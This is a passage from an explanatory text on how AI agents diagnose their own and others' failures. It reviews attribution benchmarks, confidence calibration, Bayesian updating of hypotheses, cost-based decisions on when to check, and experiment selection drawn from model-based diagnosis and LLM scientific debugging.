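Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents and one of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied. Step accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early wrong assumption can look reasonable until something that depends on it fails much later, while a late error tends to leave a visible contradiction nearby.

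Accuracy can be much higher when the failure has a known, artificial cause. *Who&When Pro*, a successor published in 2026, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers created each one by exactly replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting one failure, so they knew where the run went wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna, working step by step, found the right step in 63.6% of the test runs that Jin and colleagues used, and ReCast found it in 91.4%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already solve nearly all of them.

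These figures don't show that models can now diagnose ordinary failures. Random guessing also scores higher on the new benchmark, at 25.7%, and ReCast was trained on other runs from the same collection, so it may have learned what the inserted failures look like. Inserted failures can still be hard to find. On Bi and colleagues' 303 runs, GPT-5.1 found the step in less than 4% of cases when asked all at once or step by step, and their method raised this to about 31%.

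### How far human annotators agree

A model that scores 30% may usually miss the cause, or it may often give a reasonable answer that the annotators didn't choose. Bi and colleagues found signs of the second when they reviewed GPT-5.1's answers on Who&When. Many of the answers marked wrong named a later step in the same chain of events, such as the one where a team submitted its bad answer.

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labelled every step of the same 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed only 16.2%, two blamed 27.8% and one blamed 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good plan. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should begin with a web search will count starting with code as a mistake, while another will accept it.

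In and colleagues conclude that models are better at this task than Who&When suggests. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared this with a ranking based on the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 for algorithm-built teams and 0.44 for hand-built ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. The models find much of what experts find, but their rankings still differ considerably from the experts' on the hand-built teams' long runs. The claim that earlier low scores reflect the benchmarks and not the models' abilities is therefore too strong.

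Experts also agree more when the question is narrower. In and colleagues asked for every step that helped cause the failure, which leaves room for disagreement about minor faults. The annotators for TrajAudit looked only for the earliest decisive error in coding runs, and their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a similar measure, Chen and colleagues report 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, before the annotators discussed the doubtful cases. People can often agree on a decisive step, but not reliably enough to treat a single label as the truth about a difficult run.

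### BenchTrace: noticing, locating and explaining a failure

Who&When tests whether a model can find the step where a mistake occurred but not whether it understands the mistake, while BenchTrace tests the two abilities separately. For BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues collected 1,821 runs from six kinds of task, including text adventures, simulated households, web shopping and travel planning. Two AI models labelled the failures in each run, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the important failures. The models often disagreed about the type of failure, with a kappa between 0.23 and 0.64 depending on the task, so the labels depend heavily on the expert's decisions.

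A model then answers three questions about each run.

1. **Detection.** Does the agent's performance leave room for improvement?
2. **Location.** In which steps did the failure occur? The model may name up to three ranges.
3. **Diagnosis.** Given the correct steps, what type of failure is it, and what went wrong? Another model compares the explanation with the reference.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answered the detection question correctly in 94% and 95% of cases. These scores are weak evidence of skill at detecting failures, because Huang and colleagues kept only runs that added a new failure to the collection, and a model that always answered yes would have scored close to 100%. In travel planning, where the failures were subtler, GPT-4.1 noticed 66% of them and Qwen3-32B 60%.

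The other questions were harder. A location counted as correct if the number of steps in both the model's range and the reference range, divided by the number in either, was at least 0.6. If the failure ran from step 10 to step 19 and the model named steps 12 to 23, the ranges would share 8 steps out of 14, or 0.57, and the answer would be marked wrong. Even when the researchers supplied the correct steps, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. Their one-sentence explanations did better, averaging 0.75 and 0.60 out of 1. Each model got all three parts right in fewer than 30% of runs, and wrong explanations were the most common reason for missing that standard.

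Huang and colleagues tested whether a reflection helped later by giving the agent a past run containing a failure, then placing it in another run just before the same type of mistake had occurred. The agent avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time after a fully correct reflection and 37.3% of the time otherwise, as reported in the first section. These figures cover only operation failures.

Agents avoided the mistake in 34.6% of the 745 cases in which the model had noticed and located the failure, compared with 39.6% of the other cases. The 745 cases include 363 with fully correct reflections, in which agents avoided the mistake much more often than average. By subtraction, agents avoided the mistake in only about 21% of the 382 cases in which the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly. A wrong explanation of the right step may be worse than a reflection about something else,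 because it gives the agent a bad rule for exactly the situation it will face again.

That interpretation is uncertain because the results combine six tasks. Without reflection, agents using Qwen3-32B avoided the target mistake in 15% of household cases and 58% of shopping cases. If the model's wrong explanations were concentrated in the harder tasks, agents would avoid the mistake less often after wrong explanations, even if those explanations did no harm. The judgements of whether an agent had avoided a mistake were also only about 82% accurate.

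Models newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B may explain failures better. The closest evidence is the 2026 results on Who&When, but they measure only whether a model can find the step where the mistake occurred. BenchTrace shows that this is a poor measure of whether the model understands the mistake.

### Reading another agent's run

These benchmarks mostly give a model a log that another agent produced, so they measure how well a model finds mistaken actions in a log, and only indirectly how well an agent diagnoses its own errors.

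An agent may have an advantage in diagnosing its own run. While its context lasts, it has the instructions and tool results it was working from, and Chen and colleagues' experiments show how much that information helps. It may also have the reasoning it wrote before each action, although that text may not give its real reasons. But an agent that copied the postcode filter because it assumed the filter was harmless may assume so again when it rereads the log, while another model might not. Self-diagnosis could therefore be more or less accurate than diagnosis of other agents' runs, but the scores on those runs give little reason to accept an agent's first account of a long run without testing it.

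## Ranking causes by confidence and deciding when to act

In the last section, we knew the export was short because the agent had copied a filter that left out customers without a postcode. An agent in the middle of a run doesn't know the cause. Suppose instead that the job reads a source file copied nightly from the table, applies a time filter that should exclude only records created after the job began, and then removes duplicates. The agent predicted 10,000 rows, but the harness counts 9,400. The agent lists three possible causes and its confidence in each.

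- The time filter drops valid rows (0.5).
- Duplicate removal deletes genuine rows (0.3).
- The source file is short (0.2).

If the agent had to name one cause, it would name the filter, and it estimates that this answer would be wrong half the time. The list also includes the other two causes and suggests an order for checking them.

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rank possible causes of 12 past incidents involving Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The agents received a fault report, a recording from the truck and the code from before the fix. A hypothesis matched if it pointed to code that the fix had changed. When a single agent ranked three hypotheses, its second matched in 8 cases and its first in only 6. A more expensive system, in which several agents analysed each incident separately, named the right file in its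 first hypothesis in 8 cases and somewhere in its top three in 10.

In one of these incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some reruns it drove onto the edge. The person who reported the fault blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed that theory. The actual cause was a brief burst of speed that had switched off the truck's search for terrain it couldn't drive on. The larger system found this cause but ranked it third, so an engineer who read only the first entry would have missed it.

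The order of such a list is less trustworthy than its contents. Two engineers judged whether the larger system's hypotheses identified the real defect. One accepted at least one hypothesis in 9 incidents, and the top-ranked hypothesis was acceptable in 7 of them, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. The other accepted a hypothesis in only 4 incidents, and by that engineer's judgments the ranking was no better than random.

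### What a confidence of 0.5 claims

When an agent gives a cause a confidence of 0.5, it is claiming that about half of the causes it rates at 0.5 are real. A single case can't refute that claim, so the agent may have been right to say 0.5 even if the time filter turns out to be fine. Testing the claim requires a record of many diagnoses that someone later confirmed or ruled out.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, researchers usually group statements by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of statements that were true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 for a perfectly calibrated agent.

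The Brier score is a related measure that needs no grouping. For N statements with confidences c, where y is 1 if a statement was true and 0 if it was false, it is the average squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better. Suppose three agents each make the same four diagnoses, of which three are right.

| How the agent states its confidence | Three right diagnoses | One wrong diagnosis | Brier score |
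|---|---|---|---|
| Very high every time | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Its average accuracy every time | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Different for each case | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The figure in the first row is (3 × 0.05² + 0.95²) / 4. Most of it comes from the one confident mistake.

The agent in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong diagnosis. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that states 0.8 confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its calibration error is zero, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each failure. An agent therefore also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen success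 received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating its confidence. If a cause is real with probability p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². Only the second term depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. With p at 0.5, stating 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.25, while stating 0.9 gives a worse score of 0.41.

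### Updating the list after a test

The agent reruns the export with the time filter off, and the harness counts the rows again. (The next section explains how to choose such a test.) If the filter is at fault, the agent gives the count a 0.9 probability of returning to about 10,000, rather than 1, because the rerun could fail for an unrelated reason. If one of the other causes is at fault, it gives that result a probability of 0.1, because switching the filter off might let in about 600 rows that don't belong in the file.

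Bayes' rule combines these figures with the original confidences:

P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) / P(result)

If the count is restored, the numerator for the filter is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. It is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for duplicate removal and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for the source file. The three add up to 0.50, the overall probability of a restored count, so the filter's new probability is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90.

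| Cause | Before the rerun | If the count is restored | If it is still short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time filter drops valid rows | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Duplicate removal deletes genuine rows | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Source file is short | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Either result changes what the agent should do next. But the rerun doesn't help the agent distinguish duplicate removal from a short source file, because a restored count is equally unlikely under both. The ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 2 with either result.

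The starting figures are only the agent's guesses, but a good test makes them matter less. If the agent had started the filter at 0.3 instead of 0.5, a restored count would still raise it to 0.79, well ahead of the other causes.

### A cause that isn't on the list

The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three listed causes is real. An agent can relax this assumption by reserving some probability for a cause it hasn't thought of. For example, it could reserve 0.1 and scale the listed causes down to 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. If the count would also be restored with probability 0.1 when the real cause is unlisted, the filter's final probability is 0.405 / 0.46, or 0.88 instead of 0.90.

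Although the difference here is small, the extra entry matters more when the list is poor. An agent that has barely looked at the job might have to reserve a probability of 0.5 for an unlisted cause, and then a restored count raises the filter's probability only to 0.75. If the count stays short, the unlisted cause rises to 0.64, and the agent should look for new explanations before it tests duplicate removal. With only 0.1 in reserve, the same result would leave the unlisted cause at 0.17, behind both duplicate removal and the source file.

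An unlisted cause can also produce the same result as a listed one. Suppose the database connection dropped during the first run and cut the file short. Any rerun would then probably restore the count, regardless of the filter. If the reserved 0.1 covers causes like this, for which a rerun would restore the count with probability 0.9, the filter's probability rises only to 0.75.

People are poor at allowing for missing causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible failures into branches, for a car that fails to start. People were "quite insensitive to what had been left out", and they judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also describe how people shown a shortened tree don't move the full probability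 of the missing branches to "all other" causes. These are findings about people, but an agent that writes its own list faces the same difficulty, because nothing in the list indicates what is missing. A harness can at least require an entry for "something else" and reject a value of zero for it.

### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, a harness that makes scientific research agents keep this kind of list. Its main part is a registry that records a probability and a history for every hypothesis. The registry is append-only, so the agent can add events but can't overwrite or delete earlier ones. A hypothesis moves through the registry as follows.

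1. The agent proposes the hypothesis with a starting probability, a written reason and an observable prediction.
2. After a test, the agent attaches the result as evidence, marks it as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and states a new probability.
3. The registry accepts the new probability only if the evidence is validated. For a calculation, this means that the agent has certified that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the registry stores the evidence and leaves the probability unchanged.
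4. The agent can declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below. If it can't test the hypothesis any further, it can shelve it with a reason.

Under these rules, if the count were restored, the export agent could declare the filter hypothesis supported, with a probability of 0.90 or 0.88. If the agent had reserved 0.5 for unlisted causes, the probability would reach only 0.75, which is too low to declare the hypothesis supported. If the count stayed short, the agent could declare the filter hypothesis refuted and would have to keep testing the other two.

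Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structure a computer model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and why. In one run, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, and its tests lowered this to 0.14. It then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Both refutations stayed in the registry and redirected the search.

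They also compared the agent with a planning agent, which drew up a plan, carried it out and revised it. Both used GPT-5.5 and the same computational tools, and each ran three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and made no explicit belief updates. The agent with the protocol usually followed new evidence with an update. This is good evidence that agents don't track their beliefs unless prompted, which fits what Jiang and colleagues found about untested explanations. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the conclusions, because the comparison covered how the agents spent their steps, not whether their answers were right. The protocol also gave its agent a tool for recording updates, which the planning agent lacked.

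Across the three research questions, every hypothesis that the agent proposed with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high starting probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or that it may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough to overturn them.

Both readings have some support. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, and one would expect a hypothesis built on tested parts to do well. But 0.81 is already past the threshold for support, so the threshold does little to screen these merged hypotheses. The agent also chose the tests, certified the results and stated the new probabilities. The registry doesn't apply Bayes' rule, and it would accept a jump to 0.97 after a test that justified only 0.90. Takahara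 and Mizoguchi suggest replacing the agent's certificate with automatic checks or an independent auditor. Either could help decide between the two readings.

### How well agents judge their own work

The calculations so far have assumed that the agent's confidence is accurate. Researchers have mostly measured agents' confidence that their work has succeeded or will succeed, which is a simpler claim than a diagnosis.

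In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished code change, without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the actual success rates.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Brier score | Score for always stating the actual rate |
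|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

An agent that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, better than all three. Discrimination was also close to chance, between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before any work began tended to discriminate slightly better than reviews of the finished work, even though the reviewers had more information. The differences were too small to be conclusive, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem named the main risk and estimated a 45% chance of success. A reviewer of the finished change found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed.

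Estimating the chance of success during a run doesn't reliably help either. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked agents for an estimate after every tool call, and the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they went on. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, where a separate agent read the unfinished run, the estimates for GPT and Claude usually fell, but by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop didn't help predict failure.

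Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and chatbots estimated their scores before and after several tasks. People lowered their estimates after doing badly, but the chatbots generally didn't. One version of Gemini recognized fewer than one of 20 sketches on average and afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14.4.

Some newer models are much better calibrated, but the differences between them are large. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about a collection of financial documents and had them give a confidence with each answer. When only the relevant documents were available, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5%, but only 83% of its answers were right. Among answers Claude Fable 5 gave with at least 90% confidence, its average confidence was 94.5% and 94.8% were right. When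 Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5 became mildly overconfident in this range, with an average confidence of 93.5% and an accuracy of 88.9%. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so the true gap between Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably smaller.

Confidence in a diagnosis may be even less informative. Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, asked a language model to explain Wi-Fi faults using recordings of traffic from 87 sessions. The model's confidence in its own diagnosis was exactly 0.95 in 71% of cases, however hard the case was. One recording stopped halfway through the exchange in which a device proves it knows the password. A human expert called it inconclusive, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded that the password was wrong. The study tested diagnoses of network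 faults rather than of the model's own mistakes, but confidence that hardly varies can't be used to rank causes of either kind.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents (2026)* takes a more favourable view, arguing that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking even though it can't serve as a probability until someone corrects it. In one correction, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which lowered the average overestimate from 34 to 20 percentage points for Claude and from 39 to 26 for GPT. Claude's estimates fell more on failures than on successes, although the difference could have been due to chance. GPT's fell equally on both, so the prompt lowered its estimates without making them better at separating successes from failures.

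Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at each step the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The reward was based on the Brier score, which compares that probability with the outcome. Calibration error in simulated households fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent diagnosing a failed run needs the second ability more.

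A record of a model's past results can correct its stated confidence without any training. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retrieved 50 earlier tasks that resembled the current one and on which the model had stated a similar confidence. They averaged the share that had succeeded with a new estimate that the model gave after reading some of those cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, this reduced calibration error from 0.11 to 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the lowest initial error of the models tested, and from 0.50 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest.

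How well the method works depends on who grades the past tasks. An outside grader that was right 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded its own past work, the record was worse than one with no grades, because the model marked as correct the confident mistakes that the record was meant to expose. An agent therefore needs past diagnoses checked by something else to estimate how often it is right when it reports 0.9 confidence.

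### When to act and when to check

An agent doesn't have to be certain before it acts. It should compare the cost of a further check with the loss it can expect from being wrong. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, L the cost of a wrong fix and C the cost of the check, the agent should check first when

(1 − p) × L > C

The rule assumes that the check would always reveal a wrong diagnosis. If it would reveal only some of them, the left-hand side should be multiplied by the fraction it would reveal.

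Suppose the rerun has raised the probability that the filter is the cause to 0.90, and a further check would take 5 minutes. If the agent only has to correct the filter and export the file again, a wrong fix wastes about 10 minutes. The expected loss is 0.10 × 10 = 1 minute, less than the check would take, so the agent should apply the fix without checking further. If the harness sends the file straight to a client and the client issues invoices from it, correcting the mistake might take 1,000 minutes. The expected loss is then 100 minutes, so the agent should check first.

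Both decisions survive moderate overconfidence. Suppose that when this agent says 0.90, it is right only 70% of the time.

| Cost of a wrong fix | Expected loss at 0.90 | Expected loss at 0.70 | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes | No, act in both cases |
| 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 12 minutes | Yes, from acting to checking |
| 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes | 300 minutes | No, check in both cases |

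If a check takes 5 minutes, applying a 10-minute fix without checking first is reasonable as long as the diagnosis is right at least half the time. For a 1,000-minute fix, the probability that the diagnosis is right would have to be at least 0.995. The exact confidence matters mainly for fixes between these extremes, such as the 40-minute one.

Severe overconfidence can mean that an agent should check its diagnosis first even when the fix takes only 10 minutes. If its diagnoses were as unreliable as Gemini 3 Pro's reviews in Kaddour and colleagues' study, a diagnosis with a stated confidence of 0.77 would have only a 0.22 chance of being correct. The expected loss from trying the fix without checking would then be 7.8 minutes instead of 2.3.

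Agents seem able to follow a rule like this, at least in simple settings. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted contracts they should have declined. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and accepted only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, though its stated confidence had fallen much less.

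In other settings, the mismatch between estimate and action is the opposite. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act (2026)* reports that fabricated evidence led frontier models to commit to answers to unanswerable questions, even though their stated beliefs remained sensible. Better estimates wouldn't have prevented those mistakes.

Having the harness apply the rule is therefore safer. It can replace the agent's stated confidence with the share of similar past diagnoses that proved right, and use the developer's figure for the loss from a wrong fix. If the developer sets that loss at 1,000 minutes for any file that leaves the company, the harness will require the 5-minute check whenever the corrected confidence is below 0.995.

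## Choosing an experiment that separates the causes

In the last section, the agent tested its leading explanation for the short export by rerunning the job with the time filter off. It could also have turned off duplicate removal, counted the rows in the source file, or rerun the job unchanged. These tests differ in how much effort they take and how much the agent can learn from them about the cause.

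A discriminating experiment is a test whose result should differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Turning off the filter is one, because the row count should return to about 10,000 if the filter is at fault and stay at 9,400 if it isn't. Counting the output file again wouldn't separate the causes, because the file has 9,400 rows whichever cause is real, and under Bayes' rule a result that is equally likely under every hypothesis doesn't change their probabilities.

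Such a test is tempting because its result agrees with whatever the agent already believes. An agent that suspects the filter might reason that a faulty filter would leave the file short, find that the file is short, and treat this as support, even though a short file supports the other two causes just as well. An agent can avoid this mistake by writing down the result it would expect under each cause on its list before it runs a test.

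### Working out which parts could be at fault

Researchers worked out much of the theory in the 1980s for electronic circuits. Their approach, called model-based diagnosis, starts from a description of how a device behaves when every part works. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) contrasts this with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules of thumb about what usually breaks. An agent that lists causes from memory is closer to diagnosing from experience.

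Reiter defines a diagnosis as a set of components for which the observations are consistent with the description of the device if those components are faulty and all the others work. No smaller part of the set may meet this condition. In the export job, the components are the nightly copy, the filter and the duplicate removal. A fault in any one of them could explain the missing rows, so there are three diagnoses.

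The method becomes more useful when observations overlap. In a standard example, three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each receive 3 and 2 and should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should output 12, but A1 outputs 10.

1. If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would show 12. At least one of the three is therefore faulty. Reiter calls such a group a conflict set.
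2. If M1 and A1 worked, M2 must have output 4 to produce the 10. If M3 and A2 also worked, A2 would then show 10, but it shows 12. So M1, M3, A1 and A2 form another conflict set.
3. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict set. The minimal ones are M1 alone, A1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2.

M2 was a suspect after the first step, but it can't be the only fault because the 12 at the second adder looks correct.

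Reiter also proved that a measurement that contradicts none of the diagnoses leaves the list unchanged, as in the example of counting the output file twice. Measuring the output of M2 is more useful, because it should be 6 if M1 or A1 is the only fault and 4 under either of the two-part diagnoses. A result of 5 would contradict all four diagnoses, and Reiter shows that four new ones would replace them, each with three faulty components. Likewise, an agent that gets a result none of its hypotheses allowed should add new hypotheses rather than accept the one whose prediction came closest.

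### Choosing the next measurement

Reiter's theory says which diagnoses survive a measurement but not which measurement to make. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, added probabilities to answer that question. They measured the uncertainty over the possible diagnoses by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each diagnosis, and the sum covers all of them. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain. The best next measurement is the one expected to leave the least entropy:

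Expected information = H now − Σ P(result) × H after that result

Their program looked only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would have taken too much computation.

In the circuit, de Kleer and Williams gave every component a 1% chance of being faulty. Once both adder outputs are known, M1 and A1 each have a 0.478 probability of being the only faulty component. Measuring M3 would reveal little because its output should be 6 in either case. Measuring M1 separates the two diagnoses, since its output should be 4 if M1 is faulty and 6 if A1 is.

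They then worked through a case in which M2 and A2 were faulty and their errors cancelled out at the second adder. M1's output was 6, which raised the probability that only A1 was faulty to 0.942. That figure was reasonable, because double faults that hide each other are rare, but the diagnosis was wrong. The next measurement found that M2's output was 4, which ruled out A1 as the only fault. After one more measurement, the probability of the true pair was 0.970. Even when tests are chosen well, testing needs to continue if a mistake would be serious.

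### The calculation for the export

The same calculation works for the export. The agent gave the filter a probability of 0.5, duplicate removal 0.3 and a short source file 0.2, so its uncertainty is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 ≈ 1.49 bits (the terms shown are rounded). We assume for now that exactly one cause is real and that the tests are error-free. The table shows the row count each test should give under each cause.

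| Test | Filter at fault | Duplicate removal at fault | Source file short | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with the filter off | 10,000 | 9,400 | 9,400 | 1.00 bit |
| Rerun with duplicate removal off | 9,400 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 0.88 bits |
| Count the source file | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,400 | 0.72 bits |
| Rerun unchanged | 9,400 | 9,400 | 9,400 | 0 bits |

The first figure is the initial uncertainty, 1.49 bits, minus the uncertainty expected to remain after the experiment. The count has a 0.5 chance of returning to 10,000, which would leave no uncertainty, and a 0.5 chance of staying at 9,400. If it stays at 9,400, the probabilities are 0.6 for duplicate removal and 0.4 for the source file, which leaves 0.97 bits. The expected remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.49 bits, and 1.49 − 0.49 = 1.00.

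A test with two possible results provides at most one bit. If the agent reran the job and had the harness record the row count after each stage, it would learn all 1.49 bits at once, because each cause would make the rows disappear at a different stage.

The ranking changes if the tests are unreliable. If the filter test has a 10% chance of giving a misleading result, as assumed in the last section, it provides only 0.53 bits. An error-free count of the source file would then be the better choice even if it took just as long.

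The count usually takes much less time than the filter test, which requires a rerun. If a rerun takes 20 minutes and the count takes 1, the filter test provides 0.05 bits of information a minute and the count provides 0.72. One can also compare the average time needed to find the cause.

- **Filter test first.** It takes 20 minutes, and half the time the agent also needs the one-minute count, so the average is 20.5 minutes.
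- **Count first.** It takes 1 minute, and in 80% of cases the agent also needs the 20-minute filter test, so the average is 17 minutes.

The agent should therefore count the source file first, even though the filter is the more likely cause. De Kleer and Williams assumed that all measurements take the same effort. Under that assumption, the agent should test the filter first, because it would then need 1.5 tests on average, compared with 1.8 if it counted first.

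### When running the job again is informative

In the table, an unchanged rerun provides no information because all three causes would operate again in the same way. A rerun becomes informative once the list includes a random fault, such as the dropped database connection from the last section. Suppose the agent gives this fault a probability of 0.1 and the connection is unlikely to drop again. An unchanged rerun should then give 10,000 rows if a dropped connection was the cause and 9,400 otherwise, so it provides 0.47 bits of information.

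The unchanged rerun also serves as a control for the filter test, which would give the same result whether the cause was a faulty filter or a dropped connection. If it gives 9,400 rows again, the agent can rule out the dropped connection. Both reruns must use the same source file, because a rerun after the next nightly copy would change two things at once.

One successful run is weak evidence that an intermittent fault has been fixed. If a connection drops in one run out of five, a job has an 80% chance of succeeding without any repair. The chance that an unrepaired job succeeds every time falls below 5% only after 14 runs. De Kleer and Williams excluded intermittent faults from their method. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) listed among the field's unsolved problems devices that change over time and parts that fail in ways the program doesn't consider.

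### Automated Scientific Debugging

A program can use a circuit's description to calculate what each fault would do. Most software has no such description, but language models offered another way to generate hypotheses and tests. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Automated Scientific Debugging, which was built on the then-current version of ChatGPT. It follows a routine that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller had recommended to human programmers. The model receives a faulty function, a test that the function fails and the error message, then works in rounds.

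1. **Hypothesis.** The model proposes what is wrong with the code.
2. **Prediction.** It states what should happen if the hypothesis is true.
3. **Experiment.** It writes a command that pauses the program at a given line and prints a value, or one that changes the code and reruns the failing test.
4. **Observation.** A debugger or test runner carries out the command and returns the actual result.
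5. **Conclusion.** The model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.

After at most three rounds, the software removes the rejected hypotheses from the text and the model writes a repair. The model can't invent the observation, but it still interprets it.

The routine didn't consistently repair more bugs than asking the same model to fix them directly. The table shows how many bugs each method repaired correctly when allowed ten proposed repairs per bug.

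| Set of bugs | Direct request | Automated Scientific Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| 200 artificial bugs in short Python functions | 177 | 187 |
| Defects4J 1.2, real Java bugs | 87 | 76 |
| Defects4J 2.0, real Java bugs | 110 | 113 |

It could also take about five times as long. The stronger evidence for the routine comes from an experiment in which Kang and colleagues let the model make up the observations. The share of runs on the artificial bugs that produced a repair passing all the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model's confidence was also a sign of success only when it rested on real results. Runs in which the model announced that it had finished debugging were 12 percentage points more likely to produce such a repair when the observations were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented.

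Kang and colleagues also asked 14 students and six professional developers to judge whether proposed repairs were correct. Each person reviewed six repairs, three of them with the record of hypotheses and experiments. With the record, reviewers were more accurate on five of the six real-world bugs and did not take significantly longer. But only about five people saw each repair with the record, so the evidence for any one bug is weak. On one artificial bug, accuracy fell because reviewers accepted the model's faulty reasoning without much scrutiny. More than half of the students were satisfied with the explanations, but only one of the professionals was.

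The experiments often failed to test the model's hypotheses. Kang and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the model had rejected all its own hypotheses. In 13 of them, the program never reached the line where the model had set it to pause, so there was no value to compare with the prediction. A harness could mark such results as inconclusive so that they don't count for or against the hypothesis.

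A more basic limitation is that the routine includes a prediction for one hypothesis but not for a rival. A model testing whether the export's filter is at fault could correctly predict 9,400 rows in the output file and declare its hypothesis supported, without checking whether a rival hypothesis would lead to the same count.

### Predictions for every rival

A later software-testing method requires a prediction for each possibility. Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, gave a model a program and a copy with one small artificial defect. The model had to find an input that made the two behave differently and predict what each would do. Their software then ran both versions and compared the results.

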